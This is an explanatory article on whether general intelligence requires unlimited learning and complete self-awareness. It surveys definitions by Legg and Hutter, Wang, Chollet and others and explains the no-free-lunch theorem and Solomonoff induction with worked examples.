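# Does general intelligence require unlimited learning and complete self-awareness?

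## What is being claimed, and what is the objection?

General intelligence is the ability to handle many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the usual example. Someone who plays chess can also learn checkers, drive to a shop for milk and, after years of study, help design a rocket. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do none of these other things. The comparison comes from *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers call a machine with general intelligence an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They have no agreed test for it, and they disagree about how many kinds of problem it must handle, and how well.

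Some authors set the bar a good deal higher than breadth. They define general intelligence so that it includes learning without limit, or they credit minds with a complete grasp of themselves. Human beings seem to have neither, and so trouble starts as soon as someone puts three statements side by side:

1. General intelligence requires unlimited learning and complete self-awareness.
2. Human beings have general intelligence.
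3. Human learning and human self-awareness are limited.

Three claims cannot all be true: that general intelligence requires unlimited learning and complete self-awareness, that humans have general intelligence, and that humans are limited in these respects. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects the first, conceding that "our intelligence is not universal" while still counting humans as general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans are general. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) denies that humans are limited. He holds that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can make up for.

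The human-limits objection holds that if no human meets a supposed requirement for general intelligence, and humans have general intelligence, then the requirement is wrong. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, makes this argument in an interview with Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. Chen says many people suppose that an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that". He and three colleagues conclude that current language models already count as AGI by reasonable standards. Their argument concerns knowledge and mastery, so the other half of the requirement, self-awareness, needs a separate argument.

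If general intelligence requires something, that thing is a necessary condition for it, but not always a sufficient one. A candle requires oxygen to burn, for example, but a room full of oxygen does not light a candle. Proposals about AGI often claim that a capability is necessary without claiming that it is sufficient. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes a set of low-level capabilities that may be necessary precursors of general intelligence, but does not claim that a system with all of them will be generally intelligent.

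The claim is that anything with general intelligence can learn without limit and has complete self-awareness. A single exception would refute it, and the human-limits objection offers humans as that exception. If humans are generally intelligent, a limit on either their learning or their self-awareness is enough. Anyone who defends the whole claim by denying human limits therefore has to deny both. Deutsch's claim about what brains can think covers learning at most, so a defender would still need something like the view of the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, that a conscious mind can reflect on itself without needing any extra part and is in that sense "already complete".

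### What "unlimited learning" could mean

The three statements are inconsistent only if "unlimited" in the requirement and "limited" in the remark about people refer to the same thing. Often they don't, because "unlimited learning" can mean at least three things.

On the most demanding reading, unlimited learning means being able to learn everything. A student with this ability could, given time, pass any examination in any subject, including subjects that don't yet have a textbook. TechTarget's *What is artificial general intelligence AGI*, a trade-press explainer, comes near this when it describes AGI as a system with "comprehensive or complete knowledge", but that concerns what a system knows rather than what it can learn. A gifted newborn, for example, can learn a great deal but knows almost nothing. The word "everything" is also ambiguous. A mind with finite memory might be able to learn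 any single thing without being able to learn all things together, just as a waiter may be able to memorise any one table's order but not hold every table's order at once.

On a weaker reading, unlimited learning means only that learning has no fixed ceiling. There is always more to learn, and nothing in the learner's make-up rules out learning it. A violinist might improve every year, with no last level to reach, yet never learn a word of Portuguese. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, builds on this idea by defining AGI as a system capable of "the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge", limited only by the laws of physics. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of the unseen mechanisms behind what one observes. A system gets it by guessing, criticising and correcting errors, and can use it to reason about what would happen if things were different.

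Thomas also assumes that humans, including prehistoric humans, have general intelligence. By Thomas's definition, it follows that humans can create explanatory knowledge without bound. Thomas therefore has to deny that human learning is limited in this sense, but can accept any number of other human weaknesses. The definition allows two general intelligences to differ widely in how fast and how reliably they learn a given subject, as long as each could in principle arrive at the other's explanations.

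A finite set of rules can apply to an unlimited range of problems. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) illustrates this with school arithmetic. The table of single-digit products has 81 entries of about 7 bits each, or some 567 bits. Adding roughly 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying brings the total to about 667 bits. That is enough to multiply numbers of any length, although in practice memory limits calculators and patience limits children. A table that simply lists every product up to 99 times 99 takes about 137,000 bits and has no entries for multiplying by 100.

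Choi's example is about intelligence in general, not the learning requirement, but it helps distinguish the readings. The multiplication rules have unbounded reach but cover only multiplication, so having no ceiling does not mean covering everything. Applying the rules also involves no learning, since they stay the same however many times they are used.

The remaining reading is that learning never stops, as with a doctor who keeps up with the medical journals until retirement. This reading requires learning to continue, but doesn't specify how much the learner must be able to learn in total. Someone who memorises a new door code every month and forgets the old one would meet the requirement without building up any knowledge. AI researchers usually use "continual learning" in a stricter sense, to mean acquiring lasting knowledge or skill during use without losing what the system learned before.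 *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) includes a requirement of this sort in its list of essentials, saying that the system should learn objects, actions and sequences "incrementally in real time".

These distinctions affect what counts as a reply. If Thomas says that general intelligence has no ceiling, a critic who replies that nobody can learn everything is answering a different claim. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires the ability to learn everything can't support this by pointing out that people keep learning into old age.

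### What "complete self-awareness" could mean

The term "self-awareness" is even looser. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it as a system's ability to understand its own nature, including its properties, capabilities, limitations and role in interactions with others. That description doesn't require complete understanding, and it presumably applies to systems that have limitations. Requiring complete self-awareness turns a modest ability into a very strong one, and what it requires depends on which aspects of itself the system must understand completely.

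Complete self-awareness could mean self-description, which is having a full account of one's own structure or code. A washing machine with its entire circuit diagram glued inside the door comes close to this, at least for its wiring, but nobody would call it self-aware for that reason. Having a description is easy and doesn't require understanding it. A person could carry a complete copy of their own genome on a memory stick without being able to read any of it.

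Self-prediction takes more work than self-description because the system has to figure out in advance what it will do. Most people can say at breakfast whether they will want dessert that evening, but they are sometimes wrong. Full self-prediction would mean never getting any such prediction wrong. A full self-description does not automatically make this possible, just as someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing who will win tomorrow's game.

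*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of things that AI systems provably cannot do, defines self-awareness in roughly this predictive sense under the heading "Limited self-awareness". An agent is aware of something if it observes it and has a predictive model of it, and self-aware if that thing is one of its own internal processes. The model must be simpler than the process, so it is a summary rather than a duplicate. The survey also assumes that every process, including self-monitoring, uses some of the agent's limited computation.

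Introspection is access to one's own states that does not rely on observing one's own behaviour. Suppose you realise that you snapped at a colleague because you had skipped lunch, not because of anything they said. This is introspection if you notice the hunger directly, but not if you infer it from having opened the fridge three times, even though you may reach the same answer. Complete and accurate introspection would mean getting all such things right. People can fall short of this even when others predict them well. For example, a husband or wife often notices their partner's bad mood before the partner does.

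Self-awareness can also mean conscious experience of oneself. A toothache, for example, feels like something, and it feels like yours. Whether a system has experiences is a separate question from whether it can solve problems, and many writers on intelligence don't address it. Choi defines only intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues set subjective experience aside because it gives engineers no test that a system could fail. Experience is relevant to the three statements only when an author makes it a condition of intelligence.

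Some sources claim, or appear to claim, that AGI requires self-awareness or consciousness. Built In's *Artificial general intelligence*, a trade-press explainer, states that AGI "would need self-awareness and consciousness". *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also concludes that AGI requires consciousness, but it uses the word to mean being aware of surrounding stimuli and using that information in later decisions, which does not involve feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and remembers where the stairs are arguably meets most of this definition.

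### Who asks for both?

The two strong requirements mostly come from different authors rather than from a school of thought that defends both. Thomas's definition requires unbounded creation of knowledge but not self-awareness. Deutsch goes further, writing in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website that self-awareness has an "undeserved reputation" for being connected with AGI. He thinks programmers could easily write software that uses a mirror to infer facts about itself, but that it would be fairly useless. In his view, an AGI will be capable of self-awareness simply because it will be capable of understanding all sorts of things, including itself.

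The demands for unlimited learning and complete self-awareness are in some tension. Deutsch requires that "the whole space of ideas must be open" to an AGI, and infers that nobody could prove from the program's starting state, without running it, what it will never think. That seems to rule out full self-prediction, since a program that could work out all its future thoughts in advance could prove what it will never think. Lucas's essay concerns logic and the difference between minds and machines, and sets no standard for learning.

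Authors who do mention learning and self-knowledge together require less than unlimited learning and complete self-awareness. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* lists both real-time learning and meta-cognitive reasoning (thinking about one's own thinking). *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes* (2020) links the two more closely. It names eight conditions for consciousness, including that the learner be incremental, attentive, motivated and able to abstract, and holds that a machine must meet all eight before it can program itself for general purposes over a lifetime. But lifelong learning can still be limited, and none of the eight conditions is complete self-knowledge.

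*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book that gave the field its name, sets a lower bar than any of the strong readings. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin warn that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". They loosely describe AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems they did not know about when they were built. An ordinary adult meets both the self-understanding and the learning requirements. Under this description, there is no contradiction in saying that humans are both generally intelligent and limited.

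The same volume also contains stronger ideas. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a chapter on "fully self-referential" machines that improve themselves, including a section on their limitations, and Marcus Hutter has one on a mathematical theory of universal intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin value this work as a formal statement of "the ultimate goal of AGI work", but note that it provides no practical way to build anything. A system can fall far short of that ultimate goal and still qualify as AGI.

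## How has intelligence been defined?

Psychologists measured general intelligence in people decades before anyone tried to build it into a machine. In 1905 Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test, a set of 30 short tasks such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. Around the same time, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He attributed this to a single factor, *g*, short for general intelligence.

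*g* is called "general" because it contributes to performance on many different tests, not because someone with a lot of it can do everything. An IQ score only compares a person with other people. It would not show that all humans are unable to solve some kind of problem, because test designers leave such problems out, as the AI researcher François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

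Psychologists also disagree about whether intelligence is one ability or many, as Legg and Hutter (2007) describe in *Universal Intelligence*. Louis Thurstone argued for seven primary abilities, such as word fluency and reasoning. J. P. Guilford's scheme had 120 categories, and Howard Gardner holds that people have several separate intelligences, including a musical one. Many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below it.

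Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence matters more for the learning requirement. Fluid intelligence is a flexible ability to deal with new problems, while crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill someone has built up. A fourteen-year-old may match her parents in fluid intelligence while knowing much less than they do. Most standard tests set one-off problems and don't directly measure how well people learn. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling could therefore get a low score.

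### Seventy-one definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from reference works and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some form of the word "learn" appears in 19 of them. About six more express the idea in other words, such as profiting from experience or getting better over time, bringing the total to roughly a third.

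"Learn" appears in 12 of the 18 collective definitions, including a statement that 52 experts signed, but in only 5 of the psychologists' 35 and 2 of the AI researchers' 18. Psychologists and AI researchers more often write about adapting, solving new problems or achieving goals. These usually involve learning, so the count probably understates how many of them think learning matters.

Almost no one in the collection defines intelligence as requiring unlimited learning. The AI developer Peter Voss comes closest, with "the ability to learn anything", but he then describes a system that can acquire an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills rather than all of them.

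None of the 71 definitions requires self-knowledge. The psychologist James Drever's comes closest. He thought that intelligence in its lowest form is present where an animal or person is aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour bears on an objective, and a cat stalking a bird might meet that standard. Gardner's theory includes an intra-personal intelligence, roughly the ability to understand oneself, but it is one of seven and comes in degrees. The collection is not a random sample and stops in 2007, but if complete self-awareness were part of the ordinary or scientific meaning of "intelligence", it would be strange for all 71 definitions to omit it.

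*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) includes self-awareness, but only at the highest of three levels of intelligence. Immediate intelligence means choosing the best action here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence adds many other human traits, such as language, feelings and self-awareness. Even at this level, Rosenbloom requires only minimal self-awareness, not a full understanding of oneself.

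Definitions of intelligence differ most over whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" favours the child. Legg and Hutter argue that speed matters. Solving a hard problem at once may only show experience, and solving it eventually may show very little, since anyone can open a combination padlock by trying enough combinations. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. On that view, being able to learn anything eventually does not show much intelligence.

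### Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter condense the definitions they collected into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this statement into a formula.

At each step, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Guessing one head every time is the best policy if the coins are fair, but guessing none or two may be better if they are heavily biased. Nobody tells the agent about the bias, so it has to infer this from the results.

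The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
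- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with size. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

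There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests also reward people for following this principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated rule, a fourth-degree polynomial, fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

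The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs, and the choice of machine can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A is perfect in one and useless in the other two, while agent B is fairly good in all three.

| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
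|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1 | 0.7 |
| Y | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Z | 1/64 (6 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) | 0 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, A scores 1 × 1/4, or 0.25. B scores 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.9 × 1/64, or about 0.245, so A is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, A's score falls to 0.125 and B's rises to about 0.256, so B is about twice as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

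Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem. By a known theorem, switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of just ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple, and admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose a reference machine.

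*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the problem is more serious. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none, and sets the weights so that this environment carries 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. By choosing the machine to suit the agent, Leike and Hutter can bring any computable agent, including one that does nothing, as close as they like to the maximum score. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

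One reply is that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but they can't say what would make one natural. One could require that a short program can simulate the machine on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. And the reversal in the table took shifts of only one or two bits, because A and B were nearly level to begin with. The measure seems safest for comparing agents of very different ability, on machines that nobody has chosen to favour either agent.

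The sum covers every computable environment, but the measure doesn't require unlimited learning, because the formula sets no minimum score. Even an agent that acts at random gets a score. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do, and suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

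A high score also doesn't require success in every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The paper criticises this as a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments. For the learning requirement, it means that an agent could fail in nearly every environment and still score near the top of the scale.

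An agent with a near-perfect score could even stop learning. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, later rewards count for less. They imagine an agent that copies the actions of AIXI, the theoretical best possible agent, which no computer can run. The copy reads these actions from a stored table for a fixed number of steps, then repeats a single action forever, whatever happens. If the table is long enough, the copy's score is as close to AIXI's as one likes.

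Some learning is needed in practice, since an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can do well only by responding to what it observes. But Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its performance, so they would call an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent as a clever reasoner if it performed as well. They likewise treat consciousness as relevant only if it measurably affects performance. Self-knowledge is therefore not required, although it could raise an agent's score in environments where it helps.

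### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), which adopts much of Wang's view, explains that such a system is finite and open, and works in real time. A doctor in an emergency department works under these conditions. She can't remember all of medicine, she doesn't choose which patients arrive, and she has to treat a bleeding patient without stopping to read up on the case.

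In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang argues that most computers don't qualify, even though all of them are finite. Their resources are limited but sufficient for their goals, and they don't attempt anything beyond those goals. When a disk is too full to save a file, for instance, the user has to decide what to delete. An algorithm that needs three seconds to solve a problem usually gives no result after two seconds, and no better result if given more than three. Wang wants a system that handles such shortages itself.

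Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to mention them. If they aren't, someone might one day discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

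Wang replies that this assumes away what a theory of intelligence should explain. He argues that systems with limited resources work in fundamentally different ways from those with unlimited resources, and that giving a limited system more and more resources doesn't necessarily turn it into an unlimited one. AIXI, which is assumed to have unlimited resources, may then be a poor standard for judging real systems.

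The rat example doesn't seem to count against Wang's definition, which requires a system to cope with shortage but doesn't rate it as more intelligent for having a small brain. The example of the powerful computer does count against it, because Wang has to say that a machine with enough knowledge and resources for everything it might try to do is not intelligent, however impressive its results. He accepts this. He thinks that once people know a fixed procedure for solving a problem, solving it takes computation and no longer takes intelligence. Many people would find this unacceptable, since it means that a machine could stop being intelligent by improving.

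The dispute continues. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. This puts limits back into the definition, but in a milder form than Wang's, because resources can be bounded and still sufficient, as when a chess computer has plenty of time on its clock.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with shortage is a key sign of intelligence but think his definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. They call the first kind Resilient Experts. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light when it is cloudy, and keeping track of their own speed and direction. With so many backups, a bee rarely lacks what it needs to find its way home, yet its navigation seems intelligent.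 They call the second kind Fragile Geniuses, such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are fragile in this way, because without their culture and technology they would struggle to find food or build a shelter. They recommend giving more weight to success at complex tasks.

The bee is not a decisive counterexample, because Wang's condition applies to a system's overall situation, not to every task, and navigation is a single task. Crosby and Shevlin recognise this, and ask the reader to imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. But whether such a being would be intelligent is what Wang and his critics disagree about. The composer is a harder case. He adapts badly to daily life, but writing a new symphony is arguably a problem for which nobody has sufficient knowledge, so he may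 meet Wang's condition in music but not in daily life.

Wang's definition requires learning, because he takes adaptation to mean using past experience to predict the future and to decide how to allocate limited resources. New demands can arrive at any time, so learning can't stop when training ends. This resembles "unlimited learning" in the sense of learning that never stops. But the definition doesn't require a system to meet every demand or to have self-knowledge, and it excludes a mind that already knows everything it needs. Under this definition, people's limits are part of what qualifies them as intelligent.

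### Chollet: turning experience into skill

Chollet argues that a system can become very good at a task without being intelligent, because its developers can improve its skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, non-champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

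As an extreme example of skill without intelligence, Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has seen, together with a good response, and deals with a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. Given an endless supply of examples, this program can master any video game, but storing more data never improves its ability to generalise.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the system has to go beyond what it has practiced.

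Suppose two people each take thirty hours of Welsh lessons, and one ends up speaking it much better. She learned more efficiently, unless she already spoke Breton, a related language, in which case some of her lead comes from her priors. The result would also mean less if the final exam only repeated sentences from the lessons, because passing it would require little generalization.

The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. An intelligent system practises a task and generates a "skill program", which is a frozen version of its ability at that task. The evaluation then tests only the skill program, in situations that may be new. For a game-playing AI, the intelligent system is the method that builds and trains a neural network, and the skill program is the finished network. When an engineer writes a program to solve one kind of IQ puzzle, Chollet attributes the intelligence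 to the engineer, not the program.

The definition also needs a scope of tasks, and Chollet chooses those within human experience. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Although the human body evolved on the savanna, a fit person can run, swim, climb and play basketball, but can't survive unprotected on Venus or in interstellar space. Chollet thinks human minds are general in the same limited way. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer algorithms at finding the longest.

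On Chollet's definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree that depends on how broad a system's scope is and how efficiently it learns within that scope. Chollet rejects universal intelligence as a goal and disagrees with Legg and Hutter that every kind of mind should be measured on one absolute scale. To compare machines fairly with people, he would give both the same starting knowledge, limited to what humans seem to be born with: basic ideas about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry.

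Chollet presents this definition as useful, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A judge who makes wise decisions seems intelligent because of them, even if she has not learned a new skill in years.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces the idea of learning efficiency to Woodrow, and observes that people call children gifted for learning fast, not for knowing a lot. But it assumes that the learners it compares have unlimited data, computing resources and time. This assumption fits poorly with Chollet's reasons for his definition, since he regards unlimited data as a way to gain skill without intelligence.

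Learning is more central to Chollet's definition than to Legg and Hutter's, because a system that acquires no skills has no efficiency to measure. But the definition doesn't require unlimited learning in any of its senses. A system can be efficient even if it learns only a narrow range of tasks, has a ceiling, or stops learning when practice ends. Being able to learn any task from enough data wouldn't even be good evidence of intelligence, as the lookup program shows. The definition also doesn't require self-knowledge.

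### Sorting the definitions, and testing them

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes, neither of which concerns self-knowledge. The first is whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or be able to learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The strongest learning requirement, that a general intelligence can learn everything, combines learning with the widest scope.

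They put Chollet's definition on the learning side, with a human scope. They read Legg and Hutter as requiring performance in anything computable and emphasizing ability more than adaptability. That reading is a little unfair, because an agent that starts in an unknown environment has to adapt in order to perform. Wang's emphasis on adaptation would place his definition on the learning side, but its scope is harder to state because it depends on what the agent encounters in its environment.

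Goldfeder and colleagues also propose three tests that a useful definition of AGI must pass. It must be feasible, so that someone could in theory achieve the goal it sets. It must be internally consistent, which for them means that anything it calls general really is general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that every definition they examine fails at least one.

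Critics argue that Legg and Hutter's definition fails on feasibility because no system with finite resources could have strong ability in all computable environments. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. A more basic problem with the objection is that the feasibility test is meant for goals, while universal intelligence is a scale. A thermometer can be useful even if nothing ever reaches its highest temperature. The objection that the measure is hard to assess is stronger, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. Researchers could only estimate an agent's score, for example by testing it in a sample of environments.

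Goldfeder and colleagues consider Chollet's definition inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. But "general" often means broad rather than unlimited. A general practitioner doesn't treat every disease, and a general store doesn't stock everything. Chollet's usage is consistent because he states its scope. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that they are arguing about semantics, and answer that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal.

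Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that, and add that it wouldn't help much even if it were true, because people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

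Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. SAI requires far more learning than Wang's or Chollet's definition, but not the ability to learn everything, since tasks that humans can't do count only if they're useful. It doesn't require self-knowledge. The proposal may have trouble with the test of assessability, because humans can do a great many tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful.

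The human-limits objection doesn't apply to SAI. No human could have SAI, because it requires the ability to surpass humans, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't offer it as a definition of general intelligence, and they deny that humans are generally intelligent.

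## Can any system learn everything?

Critics of universal intelligence cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and the task is to predict from these features whether it will taste good. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

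Suppose the eater has tried five of the eight kinds. The results eliminate every rule that gets any of the five wrong. That leaves 2^3 = 8 rules, one for each way of labelling the three untried kinds. If the eater guesses that all three will be tasty, the number of correct guesses depends on which rule is true:

| Untried kinds that are tasty | Rules for which this is so | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
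| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average over the eight rules is 1.5 correct guesses out of three, the same as for tossing a coin. Any other set of guesses has the same average, because for each untried kind, four of the rules make it tasty and four don't. More experience doesn't help, because after seven kinds two rules still fit, and one makes the eighth kind tasty while the other doesn't. An eater who learns from experience therefore does no better on average than one who always guesses the opposite of what experience suggests.

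### Why the world may be easier than that

This average treats all 256 rules as equally likely, which is not a neutral assumption. It is equivalent to assuming that a coin toss decided how each kind of bowl tastes, so tasting five bowls gives no information about the other three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

Now suppose taste depends on at most one feature. Only 8 of the 256 rules fit: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each feature (such as "tasty if hot" and "tasty if cold"). Any two of these rules agree on at most four kinds of bowl, so five results always leave just one rule, and the eater will be right about all three untried kinds. The eater has the same evidence as before but has assumed more about the world.

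Wolpert accepted that some methods work better than others in practice, but he argued that anyone relying on a method has to justify believing that the world suits it, since a change in the weights could just as easily favour a rival method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights need a justification too, and that Wolpert has not given one. Some evidence also counts against equal weights. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that some programs compress pictures of natural scenery very well by finding simple patterns that repeat within them, which would not work on random pixels. This doesn't prove that the patterns will continue because, as David Hume argued, any such proof would have to assume that the future resembles the past.

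A weaker version of the theorem doesn't need equal weights. Any method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. The eater who assumes that one feature decides everything can go wrong if a bowl has to be both hot and bright to be tasty. Another eater, who considers only pairs of features, would do better there and worse elsewhere. Every such method has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it succeed in some situations and fail in others.

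In many standard methods, the user supplies these assumptions along with the data, so one method can serve many purposes. A statistician can use the same software to fit a straight line to one set of measurements and a curve to another. But this doesn't make the software a universal learner, because someone still has to choose the assumptions well. If a fixed procedure made that choice from the data, the software and the procedure together would again be a data-only method with its own bias.

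### An ideal learner that no computer can run

A bias can be very broad. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that assumes little more than that some computable process, possibly a random one, generates its data. The predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each next bit. It starts by giving every computable source a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the source's shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's later formula. After each bit, sources that gave that bit a higher probability gain weight relative to the others, and sources that gave it zero probability drop to zero weight.

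For example, the sequence 010101 rules out the program "always 0" but not "alternate". It also doesn't rule out countless programs that alternate for six bits and then do something else. Most of these are longer than "alternate", so they have less weight, and the predictor gives 0 a higher probability than 1 as the next bit.

If the source is not random, the predictor's total error has a limit:

Σ (1 − M(next bit)) ≤ K ln 2

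Here M(next bit) is the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next, and the sum, Σ, runs over the whole infinite sequence. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the total error is at most about 693 for a sequence that a 1,000-bit program can produce. Infinitely many errors can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, so the predictor eventually becomes almost certain of each correct bit.

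*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives the limit in a single line, which has three steps:

1. The true source starts with weight 2^(−K) and always predicts correctly. The predictor therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K).
2. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to the individual bits. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total of −ln M(next bit) is at most K ln 2.
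3. For any probability p, 1 − p is no greater than −ln p. The total error is therefore at most K ln 2 as well.

No predictor can foresee the tosses of a fair coin, so for random sources the result limits the errors in the predictor's probabilities. The squared differences between those probabilities and the true ones add up, on average, to at most K ln 2 plus a constant. For example, the predictor learns the bias of a biased coin.

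The limit covers the total error but not when it occurs. A source could print a billion zeros and then switch to a different pattern, so no run of correct predictions, however long, proves that the predictor has finished learning. The assumption that the source is computable could also be false. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that every known physical system is computable, apart from any true randomness. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, replies that it is hard to evaluate the claim that nature produces only computable patterns.

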